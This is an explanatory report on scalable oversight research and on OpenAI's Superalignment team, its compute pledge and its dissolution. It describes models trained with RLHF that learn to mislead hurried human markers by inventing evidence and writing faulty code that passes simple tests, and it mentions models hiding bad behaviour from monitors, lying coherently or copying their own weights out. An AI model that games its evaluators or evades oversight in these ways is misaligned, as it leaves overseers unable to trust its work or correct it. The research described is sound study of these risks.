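# Scalable oversight at frontier AI labs: staffing, compute and stated commitment, 2023 to 2026

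## What is scalable oversight, and what would show that a lab is committed to it?

Scalable oversight is research on how people can judge and correct AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check unaided. Its methods usually use other AI systems to help the human judge. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues used the name in 2016 for the problem of training AI well with limited human attention. Later definitions focus less on scarce attention and more on human overseers' lack of skill. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

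Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines its aim as feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the reasons behind the AI's output and had unlimited time to reflect. The paper gives the example of a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the lab's Go-playing program. OpenAI publicly made scalable oversight a priority in July 2023, and within a year dissolved the team it had formed to work on it. Anthropic and the British government also fund this research.

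### Where human feedback stops working

Developers shape the behaviour of chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, or say which of two they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This works because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. A person who could not write a given program may still be able to see whether it runs correctly. But RLHF trains the model to maximise human approval, which is a good target only while the people giving it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

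In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code did what the user asked or was safe to run.

People already miss errors in work far shorter than a million lines. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used ordinary RLHF to train small models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. People then had three minutes to mark each answer and ten to mark each program. Both tasks had known correct solutions, so the researchers could check the markers' judgments. On the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points after RLHF while correctness barely changed. The markers also missed more mistakes. In one version of the reading task, they accepted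 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. On programs, the rate rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned ways to get bad work past hurried markers, such as inventing evidence or writing faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests a marker was likely to try.

The models had only about seven billion parameters, which was small even then, and markers with more time would probably have done better. For the programs, the training reward was also a stand-in for human checking, though it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as one marker agreed with another. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the mechanism but a poor guide to how large the effect is in current systems.

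Wen and colleagues could measure the damage because they had an answer key, which much important work lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, covers tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Its main example is deciding what a large set of experiments implies about whether the next AI system is safe. If developers train on human approval for such tasks, the errors that survive will be the ones people do not notice, and no later check will reveal them in time. Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining options. Developers can improve the feedback, which is scalable oversight, or they can train on easier tasks and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to the hard ones, which researchers call generalisation.

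### Critics, debate and weak-to-strong training

The simplest way to improve the feedback is to give the human judge an AI critic, a model that points out errors in another model's answer. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built one for computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). In one example, a user asks for a function that opens only files inside a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path begins with that name, which looks right. The critic warned that a folder with a similar name would pass this check, as "/safedir-old" would. A reviewer who would have missed the flaw can confirm it in seconds after reading the comment.

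On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

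Somebody also has to judge the criticism, which may be as hard to judge as the original answer. Debate deals with this by letting a second AI respond. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge would not have thought of these points without the debate, and never has to list everything relevant to the choice.

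A mathematical argument suggests that debate might let a judge settle questions far harder than the judge could check alone. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which the judge cannot count. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these figures is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the false part, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge restricted to quick checks (formally, polynomial time) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who inspects a single proposed answer can settle only problems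 in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

Real debaters do not play perfectly, so in practice debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The debate experiments that Shah and colleagues survey have given mixed results.

Methods for supervising a system that outdoes every expert are hard to test, because nobody can grade the result. Bowman and colleagues take up a proposal known as sandwiching, which uses a model that is better than laypeople at some task but worse than experts. The laypeople use the oversight method to get good work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the work at the end. For instance, researchers could test whether people with no medical training can get only sound medical advice from a language model trained on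 a great deal of both valid and debunked research. In a first trial with an easier set-up, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering hard exam and reading questions. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial had only four people per task and 100 questions, so it mainly showed that such experiments can be run.

Weak-to-strong training takes the people out altogether and puts a small model in their place. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. The hope is that the larger model already has the relevant knowledge, so that the faulty labels only need to indicate which task it should do. To see how much of that knowledge came out, the researchers also trained the larger model on correct labels,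 which gives its ceiling. The comparison yields a score, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out in this form:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model's ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If a weak supervisor gets 60% of a test right, a strong model trained on its labels gets 70%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. The weak supervisor's labels produced half the improvement that correct labels would have. A PGR of 1 means that the faulty labels did no harm, and 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor. If the strong model does worse than its supervisor, the PGR is negative; a score of 55% in this example would give −0.25. *Weak-to-Strong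 Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the strong model did worse in 11 of 19 variants of an image-recognition test, when the supervisor had to label degraded pictures unlike those it had learned from.

In the language tests that Burns and colleagues ran, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels, a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). Adding a training term that favours confidence in the strong model's own predictions raised PGR to nearly 80%. Recovery was particularly poor on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task at the heart of RLHF. Researchers can compute PGR only on tasks that somebody can already mark, so it is an extrapolation to assume that a method will do equally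 well on tasks that nobody can.

Labs disagree on whether weak-to-strong training counts as scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues separate the two because they see scalable oversight as improving human supervision and their own work as trying to go beyond it. Shah and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as accepting a flawed signal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" for all work on aligning models smarter than people, including weak-to-strong training. The number of staff or papers a lab has in scalable oversight can therefore vary considerably with the definition.

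### Training a model and watching it

Critics, debate and weak-to-strong training all supply the signal a model learns from. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* ties scalable oversight to training by defining it as the problem of correctly *rewarding* intended behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge. Monitoring, by contrast, looks for bad behaviour in an existing model, either in what it does or, in chain-of-thought monitoring, in the reasoning it writes out before answering.

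Google DeepMind has been the most careful lab in distinguishing amplified oversight from monitoring. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) write in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that amplified oversight seeks the best possible judgement of any single situation, and does not necessarily extend to monitoring large numbers of them. In the lab's 2025 plan, amplified oversight belongs to the first line of defence, which tries to produce a well-behaved model, and monitoring belongs to the second, which limits the harm if the first fails. The two can be combined, with a monitor that uses little compute passing its most suspicious cases to one that uses more and relies on debate or critics. But Shah and colleagues also caution against training on a monitor's verdicts, since the model might learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. A lab that moves its researchers from debate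 to monitoring has therefore changed what it is working on, even if it still calls the work "oversight".

### Four signs of commitment

Outsiders rarely see a lab's research budget. They can look at four other signs of commitment, though each can mislead: whether the lab names scalable oversight as a priority, how many people work on it, how much compute it gets (the computing capacity used to train, run and study models), and whether results appear in papers or in products.

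Stating a priority takes little effort, and a lab can keep a program's name while changing the work done under it. A lab can also continue the work while giving it less prominence. Google DeepMind's 2024 review listed amplified oversight among three "big bets". Its successor, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), leaves the subject out of the highlights but reports a team hard at work on debate experiments. Reduced prominence may reflect a cut, or only that another area had better results that year.

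Headcounts are less precise than they look. In the comments under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a co-author told a reader that the size of the company's safety teams depended on where one drew the boundaries, and that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time people do weak-to-strong work, a range so wide that a whole team could close without changing the estimate. A team can also disappear from the organisation chart while its members continue the same experiments under other managers.

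Compute pledges can be hard to verify because of how they are worded. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised a fifth of the compute the company had secured "to date", spread over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected many teams to contribute. A pledge to a problem is harder to audit than a pledge to a team, because almost any safety work might count towards it. The promised share also shrinks as the company acquires more compute. If its total grows tenfold, a fifth of the original amount is 2% of the new total. Low spending does not necessarily show a lack of commitment, however, because some of this research is cheap. Anthropic put the cost of a weak-to-strong project carried out by nine AI agents at about $18,000.

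Publications are the easiest sign of commitment to count, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) used them to survey Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. However, papers lag behind the work. McAleese and colleagues credit their critic model to OpenAI's superalignment scalable oversight team, but their paper came out after the company had dissolved that team. Some work is also unpublished. Shah and Farquhar say that most of the effort in amplified oversight goes into debate experiments that have "not been published yet".

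Publishing research on a method also doesn't show that a lab uses it. The best method from Anthropic's AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a pair of small models but brought no statistically significant gain when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. A lab could still be using critics or debate in training without disclosing it.

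### Downgraded, reorganised or redirected

When an oversight team shrinks or disappears, there are three readings of the event, and they call for different evidence.

A lab has *downgraded* scalable oversight if it reduced the work's rank or resources while still calling the problem unsolved. The problem must be unsolved because a lab with a working solution could reasonably close the team. As of May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still find unresolved problems in both scalable oversight and generalisation, so a lab would have trouble claiming it had a solution. Evidence of a downgrade would be researchers leaving without being replaced, or compute going to other projects.

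The lab *reorganised* the work if the same research continued elsewhere with similar or greater resources. Google DeepMind offers an example from a neighbouring field. Its work on severe risks from the company's most capable models began largely inside one safety team, and Shah and Farquhar say it has since expanded and spread across a huge number of teams at Google. Reorganisation has to be shown by positive evidence, such as named people, continuing papers or a budget. An assurance that safety is now everyone's job is not enough, because a lab could give the same assurance if nobody were doing the research.

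The lab *redirected* the work if results, or a belief that powerful AI would arrive sooner, changed its choice of method. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, had concentrated on the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret. They applied it to a range of practical tasks, got mainly negative results, and moved most of their effort to other topics. Those results are a specific reason that came before the change. A belief that powerful AI will arrive sooner is harder to verify as a motive. The same lab now does more alignment work on its current Gemini models, partly in case near-future versions drive AI research. An outsider can check that the work moved but not how much the forecast influenced the move, and a lab that wanted to save money could cite the same forecast.

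A lab can redirect its oversight work and downgrade it at the same time, for example by dropping debate because its experiments failed, taking up monitoring, and halving the group in the same month. An honest account of the experiments would explain the change of method but not the staff cut.

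## What did OpenAI promise its Superalignment team, and what did the team receive and produce?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment (short for "superintelligence alignment"), and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Leike said at the time that most of the existing alignment group had joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

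OpenAI believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It had no way to steer such a system or stop it from going rogue, because RLHF works only while people can judge what a system does. The team's goal was to solve the "core technical challenges" by July 2027. According to a footnote, a solution would need evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. The company admitted that it might fail, and hoped that its findings would still help it and others plan.

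### An AI system to do the research

OpenAI planned for the team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does research on making AI systems behave as intended, and then use vast amounts of compute to have it do the rest of the work. Before relying on such a system, the team would need a training method that kept working as models improved, ways of checking the trained model, and a trial run on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Research on the training method would cover scalable oversight and generalisation, meaning how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise.

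In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview published three weeks after the announcement, Leike described the automated researcher as a growing set of tasks that people would hand over to AI one by one. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the work. If people do only the remaining 1%, the same staff can support about a hundred times as much research, and if they do only 0.1%, about a thousand times as much.

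Leike sorted the tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary engineering, such as writing and running the code for an experiment, which he expected the whole industry to automate anyway. The second was work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. His team's job was to automate the second group, whose tasks are hard to judge and for which human approval is least reliable as a training signal. He also pointed out that an automated workforce equal to millions of people would produce far more than anyone could read. He described scalable oversight as the natural continuation of RLHF under these conditions, and listed debate among its typical methods.

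The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a common objection to the plan. A useful alignment researcher has to be clever, creative, good at planning and expert in how AI systems go wrong, and a system with all those traits already sounds dangerous. He asked what would be left to solve if OpenAI could make that system safe.

Leike replied that the danger depends on particular skills, such as telling coherent lies or copying the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company, and that researchers can measure these skills separately from usefulness. He also thought that the system would not need long-term goals. It could do small tasks, such as reading a new paper and proposing the next experiment, and a person could rate the proposal immediately. Filan answered that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole project. Leike agreed, but said that developers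 could supply that context in the instructions without training the system on how the project eventually turned out.

Leike expected the first automated researcher to work on aligning its own successor, which would align the next one, and so on. He thought the methods for aligning superintelligence would look quite different, perhaps including mathematical guarantees, and said nobody yet knew what they were. OpenAI could therefore start on the plan in 2023 without knowing how to align a superintelligence, but people had to be able to tell good alignment research from bad at the first step, since every later step would build on it. They may not be able to do that by rating a proposal on the spot.

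Filan also suggested to Leike that a system able to do alignment research could equally speed up work on making AI more capable. Leike answered that the alignment community is much smaller, so alignment gains more if both benefit equally. This depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 1,000 people work on capability and 100 on alignment. If AI makes everybody ten times as productive, the ratio stays at ten to one. If each side gets the equivalent of 10,000 extra workers, the totals are 11,000 and 10,100, and the gap nearly closes. The second case requires giving alignment as many chips as capability, although alignment is the smaller field. The plan therefore depended partly on compute, so a promise of compute mattered more than a research budget usually would.

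### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said on Twitter that this was not a small amount, which was surely true for a field whose researchers had often worked with modest resources. But "to date" limits the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much the company grows, and "over the next four years" is even vaguer.

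*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), a Fortune investigation by Jeremy Kahn, draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or a percent or two for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of reading matters. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute in the first year and its total triples every year after that. Twenty per cent of the original amount is 20 units. The last three columns give superalignment's share of the company's compute under each reading.

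| Year | Company total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 2 units for three years, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, superalignment gets 2% of the compute that OpenAI uses over the four years, and less than 1% in the last year, when the automated researcher would have needed the most if the plan had worked. These figures rest on an invented growth rate, and slower growth would raise them. The fixed base can fairly be defended, since a company can hardly give away chips it has not yet bought. But few readers took the promise as a fixed quantity. The South China Morning Post dropped the words "to date" from its account of the pledge, and others later described it as a fifth of OpenAI's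 computing resources.

Under the third reading, if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could not have broken its promise before the middle of 2027, no matter how little the team received before then.

The announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. Its opening lines mentioned the new team and dedicated the 20% "to this effort" in the same sentence. Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and called the team its "chief basic research bet", but expected many other teams to contribute. Leike gave both versions when he spoke to Filan, saying the compute would go to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

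In the summer of 2024, American senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, or what the real percentage was if it was not doing so, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would uphold its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. The company also told the senators that it had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also spoke of at least 20% for safety research, according to VentureBeat.

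The 2023 text partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute. But they were to contribute to aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI described as additional to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, bias and disinformation. Once the promise covered "safety", all of that existing work could count towards it, and OpenAI could meet the target without giving any more compute to the research it had announced.

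### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

Everyone who spoke to Kahn said that the Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's allocation came from the regular company budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between these reviews, OpenAI researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute inside the company, when a new project needed it. According to the sources, leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

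The sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their OpenAI shares, or both. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known of this provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions about the compute.

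Anonymous accounts from a disbanded team deserve some caution, as its members had reason to feel aggrieved. But Leike publicly supported part of this account in May 2024, when he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His wording is milder than that of the sources, and he did not mention the 20%. Kahn's report also gives no figures for what the team received, and does not compare how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests. Chips were scarce, so OpenAI may have refused other teams too, rather than singling out its safety researchers. But it had made a public promise to superalignment and, on this evidence, leaders refused the team's requests for more compute while it was still far below the promised share. The refusals might be consistent with the promise if OpenAI planned to provide most of the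 compute later, although nobody at the company seems to have told the team of such a plan.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days, while one said it had affected the team from the start. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the dismissal. After the staff rebelled, he publicly expressed regret, left the board, and never returned to work at the company, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. Some press reports said he was still leading the team remotely, but people familiar with its work denied this. They thought he had been the only member with enough standing inside OpenAI to win arguments about compute.

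If most of the sources are right, the team lost its compute because it lost its best advocate, whereas the lone source's account would mean that the company never budgeted for the pledge. Both could be true, because a team with no reserved share of compute has to argue for its chips every quarter. It could have done poorly at this before its advocate left and worse afterward. In either case, the company's most public commitment to this research depended on internal bargaining.

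One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but Kahn does not report what those ideas were, so it is impossible to say how much of the lost work would have been scalable oversight.

### The first paper

The team's generalisation group produced its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published on 14 December 2023. The other group, which worked on scalable oversight in the narrower sense, built the code critic, but the paper on it came out too late to appear under the team's name. The team published little work on improving human judgement while it existed.

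Burns and colleagues wanted an experiment that resembled the future problem of supervising superhuman systems but gave quick answers. Earlier work had either theorised about such systems or tested methods on models that people could already supervise. They avoided both limits by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. They used a series of models that shared GPT-4's general design and training text but differed in size. The largest, GPT-4, took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is one of the smaller models, roughly as capable as GPT-2.

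The researchers tried the method on 22 sets of two-choice language questions, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, and OpenAI's data on which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred. The preference data came closest to OpenAI's everyday practice, since RLHF depends on predicting such choices. To avoid fitting their methods to the test, the researchers held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end of the project.

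Strong models almost always did better than the weak models that had labelled their training data. The amount varied a great deal between tasks:

- On the language questions, even very weak supervisors gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 20%. The largest strong models often exceeded 50%, and PGR rose as the strong model grew.
- On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. For any given supervisor, it fell as the strong model grew.
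- On ChatGPT preferences, the strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size.

The trends matter more than the averages because the gap between human supervisors and a superintelligence would be very large. The language results improved as the strong model grew, which is encouraging, but the chess results got worse, and results on the test closest to RLHF were poor throughout. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human supervision would probably not be enough to align superhuman models, and that the problem needs "qualitatively new techniques".

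They tried several remedies. The confidence term that brought PGR to nearly 80% on the language questions works by changing how training penalises mistakes. Ordinary training penalises the strong model for disagreeing with the weak label. The new version adds a penalty for departing from the strong model's own firm answer:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}(\text{prediction},\ \text{weak label}) + \alpha\cdot \text{CE}(\text{prediction},\ \text{own firm answer})$$

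CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the target answer, and α sets how much weight the model's own prediction gets. If the weak label is "no" but the strong model favors "yes", the penalty is −(1−α) ln(1−*p*) − α ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to "yes". This is smallest when *p* equals α. With α at 0, the model minimizes the penalty by giving "yes" no probability. With α at 0.75, it does so by giving "yes" a 75% probability despite the weak label. When the weak label and the model's prediction agree, both terms favor the same answer, so the extra term does no harm.

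Without the auxiliary confidence loss, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) was only about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model. The loss slightly worsened performance when the strong model was small, and it did not fix the poor results on ChatGPT preference data. In a talk shortly before the paper came out, Burns described a supervisor that was right about 60% of the time and a strong model trained on its labels that was right more than 80% of the time.

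A second remedy, called bootstrapping, was an early test of the idea behind OpenAI's larger plan, that each generation of models could align the next. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, instead of teaching the largest directly. This helped considerably on the chess puzzles, where the method worked well when the gap between teacher and student was small. It brought small gains on the language questions and none on preferences.

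For preferences, the researchers raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points by first training the strong model to write the kind of replies it would later judge, without telling it which ones people had liked. Stopping the training at the best possible moment brought total PGR to about 30 to 40%, but finding that moment required the correct answers, so the method could not be used on a task without them. The researchers did not test whether the resulting reward model would hold up against a chatbot trained to score highly on it.

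### Why the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's faulty labels can learn the task but can also learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. When the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse within a single pass through the data, as it began to copy those mistakes. Larger strong models copied them less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to do so.

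This sounds encouraging, but it may partly be an accident of the experiment. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to predict what a small language model would say. Future systems will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and are likely to be very good at predicting what a human supervisor will say, including the mistakes. To simulate this, the researchers made copying trivially easy by ending each question with a sentence that gave the weak model's answer and asked what the strong model thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

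That is an extreme case, since a real supervisor's opinion will not appear at the end of every question, but a related experiment suggests why it still matters. The experiment used sets of labels that contained equally many errors of different kinds. When the errors were random, there was no pattern to learn, so the strong model did much better than its labels. When the errors followed a simple rule the strong model could reproduce, it learned the rule and improved little on its labels. Human mistakes on hard questions are more likely to be systematic than random. For example, hurried markers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues tended to accept programs that passed a few simple tests.

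The other main weakness is that good answers to the language questions were probably in the strong model's training text in some form, since that text included people discussing science, ethics and the mood of film reviews. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a superhuman system would have to work them out, and that kind of knowledge may be harder to draw out. The researchers partly checked this with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. They trained these models to name what pictures showed, using labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier, and the models did significantly better than AlexNet. Weak labels can therefore draw out knowledge that a model never saw spelled out, at least for recognising objects.

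Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept, not as something to deploy. A plan built on these methods would have to assume that newly trained models are not already hiding goals of their own, and that AI will be somewhat but not vastly better than people for long enough to finish the research. It would also have to assume that the first automated researcher will be only moderately superhuman, perhaps with no more than a ten-thousandfold gap in effective compute between it and its supervisor. The researchers said these assumptions were not necessarily valid and that they wanted to test them. In the same December talk, a listener asked Burns how anyone would know that a strong model had generalised correctly when no answer key exists. He suggested checking whether the labels left room for several very different ways of doing the task, in which case nobody should trust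 the result, and said that most of this work was still to be done.

This was a substantial result for a team five months old. It turned a problem discussed mostly in theory into an inexpensive experiment with a score, and Anthropic later had its AI agents compete on the same score. It did not show that weak supervision was good enough, least of all for the step OpenAI's own products depended on.

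### Grants for outside researchers

Alongside the paper, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a programme in which the company and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on aligning superhuman systems. University laboratories, charities and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, in keeping with the team's wish to attract machine learning researchers from other fields.

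The grants programme listed weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability and scalable oversight first among its subjects. OpenAI originally planned $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work following up the team's paper, but then moved the prize money into the grants. This widened the programme, because laboratories working on debate or AI critics could now compete for that money on equal terms with those working on the team's own method.

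The grants did not make up for the missing compute. The $10 million, part of which Schmidt paid, is a large sum for academic research in this field, but it went to people outside OpenAI, who mostly could not train or study the company's strongest models. The Superalignment team could study weak supervision with GPT-4 because it was part of OpenAI, and grants could not give outside researchers the same access.

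### May 2024

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, the same week the company unveiled GPT-4o, a new model with a lifelike voice (Fortune, 2024). On Friday 17 May Leike, who was also leaving, explained why in a series of posts on X. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a "breaking point". Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike thought superalignment had too few resources and too little say over the company's work.

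According to TheBlaze, Altman at first replied that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do", and that it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer answer. They thanked Leike and said that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop", and what they called harmony of safety and capabilities. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe. Altman and Brockman did not answer Leike's point about compute.

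OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. It described the change as folding superalignment into its wider research.

Some people outside the company thought this was sensible. Two weeks after the resignations, The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought the separate team might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it could set safety researchers and everyone else against each other. The idea is also worth taking seriously because scalable oversight is meant to supply the signal on which a company trains its models, so it has little effect until the people who do the training adopt it. A separate team has to persuade them. It also has to ask for compute as an outsider, which went badly for this team. A researcher inside the main group could test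 a critic or a debate method on the next model as part of ordinary work.

The same report gave reasons for doubt. The new structure seemed to give more power directly to Altman, and the new safety committee, which would advise the board, consisted of him and three other board members.

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) found it implausible that the team had become obsolete, either because OpenAI had solved the problem or because it had concluded that it would never build anything so dangerous. He argued that Sutskever and Leike, who were among the most accomplished AI researchers in the world, had no need to defend a redundant team, since they could have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable, even at OpenAI. OpenAI was also arguably the best place to work on the danger they feared, so he thought they would leave only if the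 company had clearly given up supporting that work. Even if opinion inside the company had sincerely changed, he argued, ten months was too short a time to go from calling something a threat to humanity to disbanding the team responsible for it.

Salib makes a strong case that the team had not become obsolete, since nothing it had published came near to solving the problem and the company kept saying that there was more to do. His inference from the departures is less secure. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, which is reason enough to leave, and he said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike's resignation is better evidence, since he gave his reasons in public and they match what Kahn's sources said about compute. Salib also did not consider whether other teams at OpenAI might continue the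 research, as the merger's defenders expected.

Their argument is about where in the company researchers should work, but OpenAI was changing more than that. The team had lost both of its leaders. Its compute had been short for months before anyone proposed a merger, so being a separate team cannot have been the only reason for the shortage. Altman and Brockman were asking for tests of models the company was about to release, while the Superalignment team existed to prepare for models that nobody could test in that way.

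## Who has done this work at OpenAI since the team was dissolved?

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, John Schulman became the company's scientific lead for alignment. Schulman, a co-founder, had led much of the work of turning OpenAI's raw language models into ChatGPT. He held the role for less than three months before leaving in August for Anthropic, which Leike had joined in May. Schulman wrote on X that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research.

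Leike had said nearly the opposite when he resigned. Schulman had reason to be polite because he was leaving a company he had helped found, but he had also led the research that summer, after Leike left. Conditions may have improved between the two resignations, but neither man gave a figure.

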